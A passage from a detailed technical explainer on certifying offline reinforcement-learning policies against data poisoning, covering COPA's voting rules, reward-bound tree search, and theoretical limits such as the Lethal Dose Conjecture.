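In the example, with a maximum window of eight states, DPARL chooses all eight. Action 1 leads by 42 votes to 6 over those states, an average lead of 4.5 votes per state. The average lead is about 4.3 for a window of seven, 2 for a window of two, and 0 for s7 alone.

The window depends on the votes, so an attacker who changes votes can also change the window. Suppose the attacker makes the first two subpolicies choose action 2 at every state. Action 1 still wins over all eight states, by 26 votes to 22, so the attack would fail if the window were fixed at eight. But action 1's average lead has dropped to 0.5, while at s7 alone action 2 now wins by five votes to one, a lead of 4. DPARL therefore switches to a window of one state and takes action 2.

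One corruption isn't enough to change the chosen action, because it leaves action 1 with an average lead of 2.5 over eight states, while action 2 leads by only 2 at s7. DPARL's threshold is therefore 1, one lower than it would be with the window fixed at eight. Wu and colleagues suggest that this kind of manipulation is one reason DPARL sometimes gave weaker reward bounds than TPARL in their experiments.

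The certificate must hold whether or not the attacker changes the window that DPARL chooses. If the window stays the same, DPARL behaves like TPARL with that window, so TPARL's threshold applies. If the attacker changes the window from W′ to W\*, the attack succeeds only if the rival action's average lead in W\* exceeds the original action's average lead in W′. To avoid fractions, the proof multiplies both averages by W′ × W\*. It then computes the most that each subpolicy could contribute to closing the gap, sorts these contributions from largest to smallest, and counts how many can be added before the gap closes.

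In the example, if W′ = 8 and W\* = 1, the multiplier is 8. Action 1's lead over eight states is worth 36, and action 2's lead at s7 is worth 0. Ties go to action 1, so an attacker must close a gap of 37 to put action 2 ahead. Corrupting one of the first three subpolicies takes 16 from action 1's lead in the long window and adds 16 to action 2's lead in the short one, which closes 32 of the gap. That is not enough, but corrupting two closes 64, so the threshold for this switch is 1. The defender computes such a threshold for every other window and every rival action, then takes the smallest of these and TPARL's threshold for the original window.

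This certificate is valid, but its threshold can be lower than necessary because the proof makes two simplifications that favour the attacker. First, to change the action by changing the window, an attacker must make the new window's average lead larger than every other window's, but the proof only requires it to exceed the original window's. The proof may therefore count an attack as successful when a third window would have won and kept the action the same. Second, the proof measures the rival's lead in the new window against whichever other action was strongest there before the attack. If the attack makes a different action the runner-up, the rival's real lead is smaller than the proof assumes.

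Wu and colleagues leave open whether a tight certificate exists for DPARL. A computer could in principle find the exact threshold by trying every way of changing the votes, so the practical question is whether a fast method exists. With 50 subpolicies, three actions and a window of up to five states, there are already about 2 × 10¹⁸ ways to corrupt five subpolicies. By comparison, computing the thresholds for PARL and TPARL takes little more than counting and sorting.

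### When the right action has just changed

COPA's example favours pooling because it assumes that action 1 is still right at s7. Wu and colleagues make the same assumption when they describe bottleneck states as those where the subpolicies disagree but the best action is the same as before. The comparison looks different if the best action has changed, for example if all six subpolicies choose action 1 from s0 to s6 and then all choose action 2 at s7, perhaps because a lorry has just appeared.

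Over a window of seven, the totals are the same as in the original example, with 36 votes for action 1 and six for action 2. TPARL therefore continues with action 1, although no subpolicy now votes for it. Corrupting any subpolicy can reduce the margin of 30 by 6 + 7 − 1 = 12, so action 1 again stays ahead after two corruptions, and TPARL certifies this outdated choice with a threshold of 2. If the subpolicies kept voting for action 2, TPARL would not switch to it until the fourth such state.

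DPARL switches to action 2 immediately at s7, because the unanimous vote there gives action 2 an average lead of 6, compared with action 1's average lead of 4.5 over all eight states. But one corrupted subpolicy can reverse this choice. If it votes for action 1 at s7, action 2's lead there falls to 4, and action 1's average lead over the eight states rises to 4.75. DPARL then returns to the long window and takes action 1, so its threshold is 0. PARL also takes action 2, but with a threshold of 2.

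| Votes at s7, after earlier votes mostly for action 1 | PARL | TPARL, window of seven | DPARL, maximum of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three for each action (COPA's example) | Action 1, threshold 0 | Action 1, threshold 2 | Action 1, threshold 1 |
| All six for action 2 | Action 2, threshold 2 | Action 1, threshold 2 | Action 2, threshold 0 |

A defender therefore shouldn't choose a voting rule by its thresholds alone, because different rules may certify different actions. Pooling is better suited to Freeway, where moving up is usually right, than to a task that requires frequent changes of direction. In Wu and colleagues' tests on clean data, pooling reduced reward in Breakout and Highway.

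### Reading a certificate in reverse

An action certificate also applies when the defender's data may already be poisoned, because the poisoning size is the same measured from either dataset. If the clean dataset lies within the threshold computed from the defender's data, the deployed policy takes the same action at this state as a policy trained on the clean data would. TPARL and DPARL choose actions using a recent sequence of states, so their guarantee applies to that sequence.

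This holds for all three rules, because the proofs don't assume that the first dataset is clean. They start from the vote counts for one dataset and bound how much the counts can differ for any nearby dataset. Wang and colleagues state DPA's theorem in this neutral form, for a training set D and any D′ within the certified distance.

The defender doesn't need to identify the poisoned trajectories or reconstruct the clean dataset, but they do need a reason to believe that the attack was small enough, because they can't infer its size from the votes. The source of the data may provide that reason. If a company recorded almost all its trajectories itself and took only eight from outside contributors, and nobody could tamper with its own recordings, the poisoning size is at most eight. Every action with a threshold of eight or more is then the action that the company's own data alone would have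 produced. If most of the data came from strangers, the defender can't make this argument.

An attack can also remove this assurance without changing the action. In the earlier Freeway example, "move up" had 34 votes, "do nothing" had 12, and the threshold was 10. Suppose an attack of size 6 moves six votes from "move up" to "do nothing". "Move up" still wins, by 28 votes to 18, but the threshold computed from the poisoned data is only 4, so a defender can no longer rule out attacks of size 6.

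In general, an attack of size r can lower PARL's threshold by up to r without changing the action, so the defender needs a threshold of at least 2r on clean data to guarantee one of at least r after the attack. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, accept a similar weakness in their method for classifiers. An attacker within the stated limit can't make the method confidently wrong about a chosen input, but may be able to make it unconfident.

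Balcan and colleagues also object that certificates based on vote margins show only that a prediction is stable. Even when read in reverse, COPA's certificate shows only that the deployed policy agrees with the clean policy, which may be wrong. The method from Balcan and colleagues certifies that a prediction is correct, but it requires stronger assumptions. The defender must know a family of classifiers that contains the true rule, and the clean data must follow that rule without error.

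Suppose an attacker has altered at most 2% of the examples. The true rule still fits at least 98% of them, so it must be one of the classifiers in the family that fit that many. If all of these classifiers give the same answer for a new input, that answer is correct; otherwise, the method can't certify any answer at that level of corruption.

These assumptions seem hard to meet with recorded games. A log of play, especially by agents still in training, contains many poor moves, so even a clean dataset doesn't label each state with its best action. Balcan and colleagues extend their method to data that no classifier in the family fits perfectly, but the guarantee is weaker because the method can then make a mistake wherever every low-error classifier in the family makes the same one. For offline reinforcement learning, an action certificate may realistically guarantee only agreement with the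 clean policy, and the defender has to establish separately that the clean policy performs well.

### Only the states that tests have reached

To certify actions, COPA runs the aggregated policy through an episode and computes a threshold at each step. Wu and colleagues averaged their results over 20 episodes, each with up to 1,000 steps in the Atari games and up to 30 in Highway. That gives thresholds for at most 20,000 states in each Atari game and 600 in Highway, some of which may be repeats.

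Each threshold applies only to the state it was computed for, so high thresholds at the tested states don't guarantee anything about a state that never came up. If none of the 600 Highway states included a car braking sharply in front of the agent, the results would give no guarantee about how a poisoned policy would respond to one. With TPARL and DPARL, even a tested state may have a different threshold if the agent reaches it by another route, because the earlier votes in the window will be different. Gao and colleagues make the related criticism that the guarantees of DPA and similar methods for classifiers depend on how the model performs on each input, which the defender can check only by running the model on it.

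The defender can keep computing thresholds after deployment, because this requires only the votes the subpolicies already cast. A vehicle could compute the threshold before each action and slow down whenever it was too low. This would protect against acting on a narrow majority, but an attacker could make the vehicle slow down at chosen states by narrowing the majority there.

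## Proofs about total reward: searching every course an episode could take

To bound total reward, COPA works out which actions an attack of a given size could cause at each state, follows every episode those actions could produce, and reports the lowest total reward among them. It can't build this bound from thresholds for single actions, because one changed action can lead to states nobody has certified.

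### How one changed action spreads

In an invented two-step game, 11 subpolicies vote under PARL between two actions, "up" and "wait", with ties going to "up". At the start, the vote is 8 to 3 for "up". If the agent moves up, it reaches the lane, where the next vote is 11 to 0 for "up". If it waits, it stays at the kerb, where the next vote is only 6 to 5 for "up". The diagram shows every possible episode and, beside each action, the smallest poisoning size at which the aggregated policy could take that action.

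```
start
├── up   (size 0, reward 3) → lane
│       ├── up   (size 0, reward 4)   total 7  (clean episode)
│       └── wait (size 6, reward 1)   total 4
└── wait (size 3, reward 1) → kerb
        ├── up   (size 0, reward 4)   total 5
        └── wait (size 1, reward 1)   total 2
```

The clean policy moves up twice and earns 7. Its thresholds are 2 at the start and 5 in the lane, so no attack of size 2 or less can change the episode. An attack of size 3 can make the agent wait at the start, the only state in the clean episode where the action can change. Waiting leaves the agent at the kerb, where one corrupted subpolicy can change the vote, so the same attack can make it wait again and earn only 2. Waiting at the start earns 2 points less than moving up, but subtracting only that loss from 7 gives 5, which is too high for a lower bound because it leaves out the second wait.

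COPA's search adapts one that Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) developed in *CROP* for attackers who tamper with what a trained agent sees. The paper points out that a stronger attack can change the action at more steps and choose from more actions at each of those steps. A threshold gives only the attack strength at which the clean action stops being safe, so the search must also determine which other actions become possible and at what strength.

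### The actions an attack could cause

A possible action set for poisoning size K is a set of actions that is certain to contain the aggregated policy's choice after any attack of size K or less. The set may also include actions that no attack could cause. The reward bound is still valid in that case, but it may be lower than necessary because the search includes episodes that can't happen.

For PARL, Wu and colleagues give a formula for the smallest valid set. Action a belongs to it if

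Σ max { n(a′) − n(a) − K + t(a′), 0 } ≤ K

where the sum runs over all other actions a′, n is the vote count and t is the tie-breaking term from PARL's threshold. An attacker who wants action a does best to make all K corrupted subpolicies vote for it, which brings it to n(a) + K votes. Any rival that would still beat it has to lose its excess votes, and the sum adds up these excesses. Corrupting K subpolicies takes at most K votes away from the rivals, so the attack fails if the sum is larger than K.

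Suppose 20 subpolicies cast 10 votes for action 1, nine for action 2 and one for action 3, with ties going to the lower-numbered action. A simple test of whether an attack of size 5 could make the policy take action 3 compares action 3 only with the leader, action 1. Action 3 trails by nine votes, and moving five votes from action 1 to action 3 changes the margin by 10, so the test counts action 3 as possible. But the votes would then be 5, 9 and 6, and action 2 would win.

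At size 5, the exact formula excludes action 3. Five extra votes would give it six, so for it to win, action 1 would have to lose five votes and action 2 four, but the attacker can remove only five in total. Size 6 isn't enough either, because action 3 would have seven votes and the other 13 would leave one of its rivals with at least seven. At size 7, the attacker can produce votes of 6, 6 and 8, so action 3 wins. The margin test would therefore make the search explore action 3 unnecessarily at sizes 5 and 6. With only two actions, the two tests always agree.

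Wu and colleagues also prove that the PARL set is tight. For every action in the set, they construct a dataset with poisoning size at most K that makes the policy take that action, using the same memorising learner from their single-action proofs.

### Larger sets for TPARL and DPARL

To decide whether the wanted action belongs in TPARL's set, the defender compares it with one rival at a time. For each rival, the defender works out how much corrupting each subpolicy could reduce the rival's lead over the window, then adds up the K largest reductions. The wanted action is in the set if, for every rival, this total is enough for it to overtake that rival.

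The weakness of this test appears even with a window of one state, where TPARL is the same as PARL. In the example with 10, nine and one votes, action 3 trails action 1 by nine votes and action 2 by eight. Corrupting five subpolicies that vote for action 1 closes a gap of 10, as does corrupting five that vote for action 2, so action 3 passes both comparisons. But the two comparisons use different subpolicies, ten in total, and the attacker can corrupt only five. The TPARL formula therefore allows action 3 at size 5, although the exact PARL formula excludes it.

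DPARL's set of possible actions contains the clean action, every action that TPARL's test admits for the window DPARL chose, and every action that could win by making DPARL switch to another window. The condition for a switch is slightly looser than necessary. In COPA's example with six subpolicies and eight states, the proof about single actions shows that one corruption can't change action 1, but the printed formula for the reward search lists action 2 as possible at poisoning size 1. A reward bound computed from that formula could therefore start to fall one size too early. Wu and colleagues suggest that DPARL's reward bounds are sometimes lower than TPARL's also because DPARL's set is difficult to compute.

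### Set cover and the exact set for TPARL

Wu and colleagues prove that finding the smallest valid set for TPARL is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Their proof shows that a fast method for TPARL would also solve set cover, which is already known to be NP-complete.

Set cover is the problem of deciding whether K groups, chosen from a list, can together include every item. Suppose the items are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the groups are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, and K is 2. The answer is yes, because {1, 2} and {3, 4} together include all four items.

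The proof turns this puzzle into an attack on a vote. Each item becomes a rival action, and each group becomes a subpolicy that votes at least once for every item in the group. The attacker wants the policy to choose another action, the target, which starts with no votes. In this example the window is 12 states long, so two corrupted subpolicies can give the target 24 votes. The proof adds eight subpolicies so that each rival also has exactly 24 votes. Rivals win ties against the target, so the attacker must take at least one vote from each of the four rivals.

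Corrupting the subpolicies for {1, 2} and {3, 4} does this, and the target wins. Corrupting those for {1, 2} and {2, 3} leaves rival 4 with 24 votes, and rival 4 wins the tie. Each of the eight added subpolicies votes for only one rival, so corrupting one of them is never better than corrupting the subpolicy for a group that contains that rival. Only one of the 55 pairs among the 11 subpolicies succeeds. An attack of size K can force the target exactly when K groups cover all the items, so computing the exact action set would also answer the set cover question.

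Wu and colleagues regard this as a sign of TPARL's robustness. An attacker who wants any change of action can quickly find the smallest set of corruptions that works, while one who wants a particular action faces an NP-complete problem. This reading seems too favourable to TPARL, because NP-completeness concerns how the difficulty of the hardest cases grows, and this construction needs many actions. Even the small example uses 41 actions, most of them fillers that receive a single vote.

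Freeway has three actions, so the target action has only two rivals to beat. A program can go through the subpolicies one by one, keeping a table of the largest possible reduction in one rival's lead for each number of corruptions and each possible reduction in the other rival's lead. With up to 25 corruptions and a window of four states, the table has about 5,000 entries, so it is easy to compute. An attacker could use this method to choose which subpolicies to corrupt, and a defender could use it to replace TPARL's larger set with the exact one.

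Even with many actions, an attacker doesn't need the smallest attack, and may easily find one that corrupts a few more subpolicies than necessary. NP-completeness also has no bearing on how hard it is to gain control of a subpolicy with a single forged trajectory, which may be the hardest part of a real attack.

### Searching the tree

COPA-Search begins at poisoning size 0, where the only episode is the clean one. At each state, it computes the possible action set, follows every action in it, and finds the next poisoning size at which the set would grow. It queues each action that isn't yet possible, along with the states and reward so far and the size at which the action becomes possible. The queue keeps the smallest size at the front.

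Once the search has followed every episode possible at the current size, the lowest total reward among them is the bound for that size. The search then moves to the size at the front of the queue and explores the new branches. It skips the sizes in between because no set along the explored episodes changes at those sizes.

In the invented game, the search starts with the episode that earns 7 and queues "wait" at the start with size 3 and "wait" in the lane with size 6. It jumps to size 3 and follows the agent to the kerb. Both actions are possible there because waiting needs only size 1, and they lead to totals of 5 and 2. The bound is therefore 7 for sizes 0 to 2, and 2 from size 3.

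At size 6, "wait" in the lane comes to the front of the queue, but an episode that takes it has already earned 4. If no reward can be negative, this episode can't end below the current bound of 2, so the search prunes that branch. In a longer game, the pruned branch might contain thousands of episodes. The search never needs to reopen it, because the bound can only fall as the poisoning size grows. In *CROP*, Wu and colleagues made pruning possible in one Atari game by scoring a lost ball as zero instead of a negative number.

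COPA's printed pseudocode differs from this description in two places. It records the bound for a poisoning size before exploring the branch that opens at that size, so for the invented game it would give 7 as the bound at size 3. At each state, it also queues only the next actions to become possible, so an action that needs a still larger attack may never enter the queue. Both errors would make the bound too high and overstate the guaranteed reward, so the prose description is safer to implement.

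Following a single bad-looking episode takes much less computation than searching them all. Oikarinen, Weng and Daniel (2020) do this for tampering with an agent's inputs in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*. At each step, their method lists the actions the tampering could cause and takes the one the policy rates lowest. This needs only one pass through the game, but the lowest-rated action doesn't always lead to the lowest total reward, so the result is an estimate and the true worst case may be lower.

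### One poisoned dataset for the whole episode

The PARL reward certificate's bound on total reward can be too low, because the search lets the attacker corrupt a different group of subpolicies at each step, whereas a real attacker must choose one poisoned dataset before the episode begins. COPA's overview of its results calls the certificate tight, but the proof of tightness covers only the action set at a single state.

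Suppose three subpolicies vote on the action at each step of a three-step game. At each step, "up" earns one point and "wait" earns nothing, and the votes don't depend on what happened earlier.

| Step | Subpolicy 1 | Subpolicy 2 | Subpolicy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up | up | wait |
| 2 | wait | up | up |
| 3 | up | wait | up |

"Up" wins every vote by 2 to 1, so the clean policy earns 3. At each step, an attacker could reverse the result by corrupting one of the two subpolicies that vote for "up". COPA-Search therefore treats "wait" as possible at all three steps and returns a bound of 0 for attacks of size 1. But each subpolicy votes for "up" at only two of the steps, so corrupting one subpolicy can change only two results and reduce the reward to 1 at worst.

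The bound of 0 is valid but pessimistic. A tighter search would have to track which subpolicies the attacker has already corrupted along each branch, then check whether some group of K subpolicies could cause every change on that branch. This check looks much like the set cover problem. The exact certificate that Chen and colleagues devised for a whole test set poses a similar difficulty, because computing it is NP-hard.

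### Finite actions, fixed outcomes and short episodes

COPA's voting rules require a finite list of actions. The search also requires that list to be short, because each extra action multiplies the number of possible episodes.

The time the search takes depends mainly on how many states it explores. If two actions are possible at every step, there are about a billion episodes of 30 steps and about 4 × 10²² of 75 steps. Pruning can remove most of these, and different episodes may pass through the same states, but in the worst case the number of states still grows exponentially. Wu and colleagues argue that the search may have to explore all of these states to give a guarantee that makes no assumptions about the game.

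The search is easiest when the attack is very weak or very strong, because a weak attack creates few branches and a strong one quickly lowers the bound to the minimum possible reward. With 50 subpolicies under PARL, an attack of size 26 can control a majority at every state, so the bound cannot exceed the lowest reward that any sequence of actions would earn. In Freeway that reward is zero, and the pruning rule ends the search once the bound reaches zero.

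To limit computation, Wu and colleagues computed reward bounds for only the first 400 steps of Freeway and the first 75 of Breakout. They searched Highway's much shorter episodes in full. The Freeway bound is also valid for a complete game, since later steps can't take points away, but it is weak because it excludes any points scored after step 400.

The search also assumes that the environment is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. The Atari games meet this condition if the defender fixes the random seed at the beginning of an episode. The starting state has to be fixed too. Wu and colleagues warn in *CROP* that the bound applies only to the starting state at the root of the tree. If a game has several starting states, the defender can run a separate search from each one and average the bounds, weighting each by how often the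 game starts there.

The defender doesn't need a written model of the environment, but must be able to return to an earlier state and try a different action. This is easy in a game or simulator, but usually impossible on a real road or with a real patient. There, the defender would need a simulator to compute a reward bound. The certificate would then cover the reward in the simulator, and would be informative about the real world only to the extent that the simulator is accurate.

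For random environments, Wu and colleagues propose repeating the same action at the same state many times and adding a branch for each next state that appears. The resulting bound would hold with high probability instead of certainty. They don't test the idea, and it could take many repetitions. To have a 99.9% chance of seeing an outcome that occurs 1% of the time, the defender would have to repeat the action about 690 times, and do the same at every other state in the tree.

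The chance of meeting a rare outcome that the sampling missed would also grow with the length of the episode. If such outcomes have a combined probability of 1% at each step, an episode of 30 steps stays within the explored tree only 74% of the time. The search in *CROP* has a related problem because it estimates the agent's choices from random samples. Wu and colleagues calculate its overall confidence as (1 − α)^N, where α is the chance of error at one state and N is the number of states the attacker could affect. With their setting of α = 0.05, the confidence falls below one half once N reaches 14. A defender who samples transitions would need a very small chance of error at each state, which requires still more repetitions.

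## Proven limits on how much poisoning any learner can tolerate

Certificates from DPA and from all three of COPA's voting rules can't exceed u/2, where u is the number of partitions, however large the dataset is. An attacker who controls more than half of the subpolicies can make them all vote for the same action at every state, and that action then wins over any window. This limit comes partly from voting, but theoretical work suggests that any defence would face a similar limit.

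### Half the number of partitions

With 50 partitions, the ceiling is 25, or 12 replaced games. Doubling the dataset while keeping 50 partitions would double each subpolicy's data but leave the ceiling at 25. The defender can raise the ceiling only by using more partitions, which leaves less data in each, as the table shows for the 121,892 Freeway trajectories.

| Partitions | Trajectories per subpolicy | Highest possible threshold | Share of the dataset |
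|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4,063 | 15 | 0.01% |
| 50 | 2,438 | 25 | 0.02% |
| 100 | 1,219 | 50 | 0.04% |
| 1,000 | 122 | 500 | 0.4% |
| 2,438 | 50 | 1,219 | 1% |

If each subpolicy trains on m trajectories, the ceiling is 1/(2m) of the dataset, whatever the dataset's size. To withstand 1% poisoning, a defender therefore needs an algorithm that can learn Freeway from about 50 games. Wu and colleagues used at most 100 partitions. Subpolicies with too little data also disagree more, so actual thresholds may be well below the ceiling.

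### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes that every defence faces this trade-off. Suppose the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify a given input accurately. The conjecture is that no defence trained on N examples can tolerate more than N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor.

More exactly, n is the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner gives the input its most likely label with at least a fixed probability τ. Under the conjecture, for any learner trained on N examples, some attack makes the learner no better than guessing while changing, on average, at most a constant times N/n examples. The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can add and remove examples. The conjecture excludes learners that ignore their data, such as one that always answers "7".

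Wang and colleagues prove one case, in which the labels of different inputs are unrelated, so a learner can only memorise them. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common inputs and 100,000 training examples. A learner needs about 1,000 examples for a 63% chance of having seen a particular input, so N/n is about 100. The training set also contains about 100 copies of that input, and if an attacker deletes them all, any learner can only guess its label.

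DPA comes fairly close to this limit. With 100 partitions of 1,000 examples, about 63 classifiers have seen the input and vote correctly, while the others guess. If the guesses are spread evenly, the vote margin is about 63 and the certificate about 31. In general, using N/n partitions gives a certificate that is a fixed fraction of N/n, as long as the learner gives the right answer a clear lead. If the conjecture is true, no other defence can beat DPA by more than a constant factor, though that factor can still matter, and is about three in this example.

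The conjecture is also a reason to look for better learners instead of better voting rules. Wang and colleagues added randomly altered copies of the images to the training data for DPA's classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the classifiers then reached similar accuracy with half the data, so the researchers could double the number of partitions, which roughly doubled the attack size DPA tolerated. On the German traffic signs, the tolerated attack size more than tripled.

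They also prove the conjecture for a task with k groups of inputs, where the learner only has to work out which of k labels belongs to which group. A third proof, for classes that form overlapping clouds of points, seems incomplete because it shows only that a learner needs at least a certain number of examples, while the conjecture also requires that about that many are enough. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) lists only the first two cases as rigorously proved.

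The missing step matters when labels are noisy. Suppose an input has label 1 in 51% of examples and label 0 in the rest. A learner needs about 4,100 examples to predict label 1 with 90% probability, so with a million examples N/n is about 244. But if a learner counts all million labels and predicts the more common one, an attacker would have to add about 20,000 zeros to reverse the prediction, because there would be about 510,000 ones and 490,000 zeros. The gap between the two figures grows as the labels approach an even split, so no single constant can work for every task. The conjecture is more plausible where the right answer is clear.

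*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar relationship for classifiers with two labels, where some rule in a known family fits the clean data perfectly. If the attacker replaces a share η of the examples, the lowest error any learner can guarantee is proportional to η times the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the family of rules is. To keep the error below 1%, the share can therefore be at most roughly 0.01 divided by the VC dimension. Learning to that accuracy from clean data takes roughly the VC dimension divided by 0.01 examples, so the number of poisoned examples a learner can tolerate is again about N/n. Unlike the conjecture, which concerns each input separately, this result concerns the average error over all inputs.

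### From labelled examples to trajectories

COPA's certificates show that voting can tolerate a number of poisoned trajectories proportional to N/n, where n is the number of trajectories a subpolicy needs. But nobody appears to have proved a matching upper bound for policies, which would show that no defence can do much better.

One of the arguments Wang and colleagues give for the conjecture does apply to trajectories. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that two environments give to the same event in the data. Telling the environments apart takes at least about 1/δ samples, and an attacker can make N samples from one look like samples from the other by changing about δN of them. Each sample can be a whole trajectory if the trajectories are drawn independently.

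Suppose a certain traffic pattern appears in one in 1,000 Freeway trajectories, or about 122 of the 121,892, and nothing else in the data shows how to respond to it. If an attacker deletes those trajectories, no learner can infer the right response. No defence can therefore tolerate 122 deletions at that state. This limit is about five times the ceiling for 50 partitions.

The independence assumption is doubtful for the Atari data, which record agents as they improved, so later games depend on what an agent learned from earlier ones. It is also harder to determine n for a policy, because an action's value depends on everything that happens afterwards. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline reinforcement learning, describes a worst case in which the number of samples needed grows as (d/2)^H, where d is the number of features describing each state and action and H is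 the number of steps. With four features and 30 steps, that is about a billion samples. N/n would then be less than one for most datasets, so the conjecture would imply that no learner could tolerate any poisoning.

### What corruption costs in linear environments

Another line of theory deals with reinforcement learning directly and measures how far a policy trained on corrupted data falls short of the optimal policy, rather than whether its actions stay the same. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) study linear environments, where the average reward and the probability of each next state are linear functions of d features. These include environments where each state-action pair has its own table entry, in which case d is the number of pairs. The attacker may replace a share ε of the transitions, whereas COPA counts corrupted trajectories.

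Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a loss smaller than about dHε in every such environment, where H is the length of an episode. More data does not lower this limit, because ε is the poisoned share of the data. The limit holds even if the attacker changes only rewards and the learner chooses which states and actions to record.

In the proof, the attacker concentrates on the rarest state-action pair. Suppose there are 50 pairs, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and ε is 1%. The rarest pair makes up at most 2% of the data, so the attacker can alter half of its records and raise its average reward by up to 0.5. If the action in that pair was 0.25 worse than another action, it can now look 0.25 better. Clean data from an environment where it actually is 0.25 better could contain the same records. The learner can't distinguish the two cases, so whichever action it chooses, it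 loses 0.25 per step in one of them.

With 100 features and 1% corruption, dHε equals H, the highest total reward possible. In ordinary classification and regression, the error from corruption need not grow with the number of features. Reinforcement learning differs because the learner has to estimate many separate rewards from one dataset, and the attacker can concentrate all the corruption on one of them.

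### Coverage, and knowing how much is corrupted

An algorithm can come close to this limit only if the data cover the environment well. In the tabular case, full coverage means that every state-action pair makes up at least a share ξ of the data. Zhang and colleagues estimate the value of each action by working backwards from the last step, using regression that resists outliers. With full coverage, the loss from corruption is at most about H³ε/ξ. Since ξ cannot exceed 1/d, this bound is H³dε at best, which matches the lower limit except for a factor of H². If ε is larger than ξ, the attacker can alter every record of the rarest pair, and the guarantee is useless.

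Real recordings seldom cover everything, so a weaker condition requires only that the data cover what one good policy would do. The bound then grows with √ε instead of ε, which is a large difference for small attacks. When ε is 0.01%, for example, √ε is 1%. The algorithm also lowers its estimate for any action with few records. The size of that reduction depends on ε, so the algorithm needs ε, or a close upper limit on it, as an input.

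Zhang and colleagues prove that this requirement is unavoidable without full coverage. Suppose a learner chooses between two actions, and 1% of the records are for the first. All of those show a reward of 1, while the second action averages 0.5. If the data is clean, the first action is best. But the first action may really earn nothing, and an attacker may have altered all of its records. A learner that does well on clean data must choose the first action, so if the data is poisoned, it earns 0.5 less than it could have. *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2024) extends this impossibility result to games between two opponents.

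COPA can train its subpolicies without knowing ε, which doesn't contradict the proof. The altered records in the example could reach every partition and produce a unanimous vote for the wrong action. COPA's certificate would still be correct, because it covers only attacks up to size u/2.

Later papers extend such bounds to more kinds of learners and data. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, go beyond linear environments by giving less weight to records unlike the rest of the data. They measure corruption as a total amount, ζ, instead of a share. Their method's loss is proportional to ζ/N if the data cover the environment well, and they prove a matching lower limit for linear environments. Their theory requires ζ to be known, but in their experiments they tune a setting in its place. Ye, He and colleagues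 (2024), in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, prove a similar bound for algorithms that first learn a model of the environment, and this bound is within a factor of H of the lower limit.

Tran, Nika and colleagues (2025) prove the result closest to COPA's setting in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, where the attacker corrupts a share of whole trajectories. They assume that only s of the d features matter, without knowing which ones. For data that cover one good policy, their bound grows with √(sε) instead of √(dε), a reduction by a factor of about 22 if 20 of 10,000 features matter. Their guarantee also remains useful when there are more features than trajectories, whereas earlier guarantees become meaningless.

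None of this removes the square root of ε when coverage is weak. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) studies learners that infer rewards from people's judgements. Its bound is nearly proportional to ε with full coverage but grows with the fourth root of ε under a weaker condition. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) still has a bound that grows with √ε under weaker coverage, and describes as an open question whether the true limit is higher than the known one.

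### Bounds that a defender cannot evaluate

A defender can't use these formulas to certify a trained policy, because the formulas contain unknown constants and depend on how well the clean data covered the environment, which a defender with poisoned data can't measure reliably. Under the weaker condition, they also depend on how often a good policy would visit each state, and the defender may not have such a policy. The bounds apply to particular algorithms under assumptions that a deep network playing Atari is unlikely to meet.

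Even under favourable assumptions, the bound can be too loose to be useful. An attack on 25 Freeway trajectories corrupts about 0.02% of the data. With a single feature and perfect coverage, H³ε/ξ is about 13,000 points over the 400 steps for which Wu and colleagues computed reward bounds. Freeway awards at most one point per step, so no policy could lose more than 400 points.

COPA avoids these unknowns because it computes its certificates using only the subpolicies' votes and, for reward bounds, a simulator. However, the certificates don't measure how far a policy is from optimal.

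Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, solve an optimisation problem to test whether an attacker in a particular linear environment could make a chosen policy look best at every state it visits without changing the rewards that policy earns. If so, the attacker has to alter rewards only when the learner deviates from the policy, which happens less and less often. Otherwise, the total change the attacker must make to the rewards grows in proportion to the number of episodes, even against a learner with no special defence. The test applies to learners that keep interacting with the environment and attackers who change only rewards. For more complex environments, they first fit a linear approximation, and they warn that the approximation's robustness may not carry over to the original.

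## Certificates computed for trained policies

With 50 partitions, no COPA threshold can exceed 25. A trained policy's thresholds depend on how often its subpolicies agree. Wu and colleagues computed average thresholds of about 17 in Freeway and about 2 in Breakout, both Atari games, and about 7 in Highway, a driving simulator.

### Environments, algorithms and episodes

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks and scores when the ball hits them. In Highway, the agent drives among other vehicles for 30 steps. Wu and colleagues trained subpolicies with DQN, QR-DQN and C51. QR-DQN represents the distribution of future reward as a set of equally likely values, while C51 assigns probabilities to a fixed list of values. They trained each Atari subpolicy for 50 epochs. They split the defender's data into 30 or 50 partitions, and for Highway also into 100. TPARL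 used a window of four steps.

The Freeway recordings probably show an agent learning the game from scratch. *DQN Replay Dataset* (Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi) describes logs of five training runs for each Atari game, with about 50 million transitions per run. Dividing those 250 million transitions by the 121,892 trajectories in the Freeway dataset gives about 2,050 transitions per trajectory, the length of a full game. If Wu and colleagues used these logs, the early trajectories contain a lot of poor play.

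For action thresholds, Atari episodes were limited to 1,000 steps, which is 67 seconds of play, or about half a game of Freeway. The 20 test runs used the same subpolicies and differed only in the game's randomness, so the spread between runs doesn't show how much the thresholds would change if the defender retrained with different random seeds.

### Average thresholds

The table gives the average threshold per step. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest average among the three learning algorithms.

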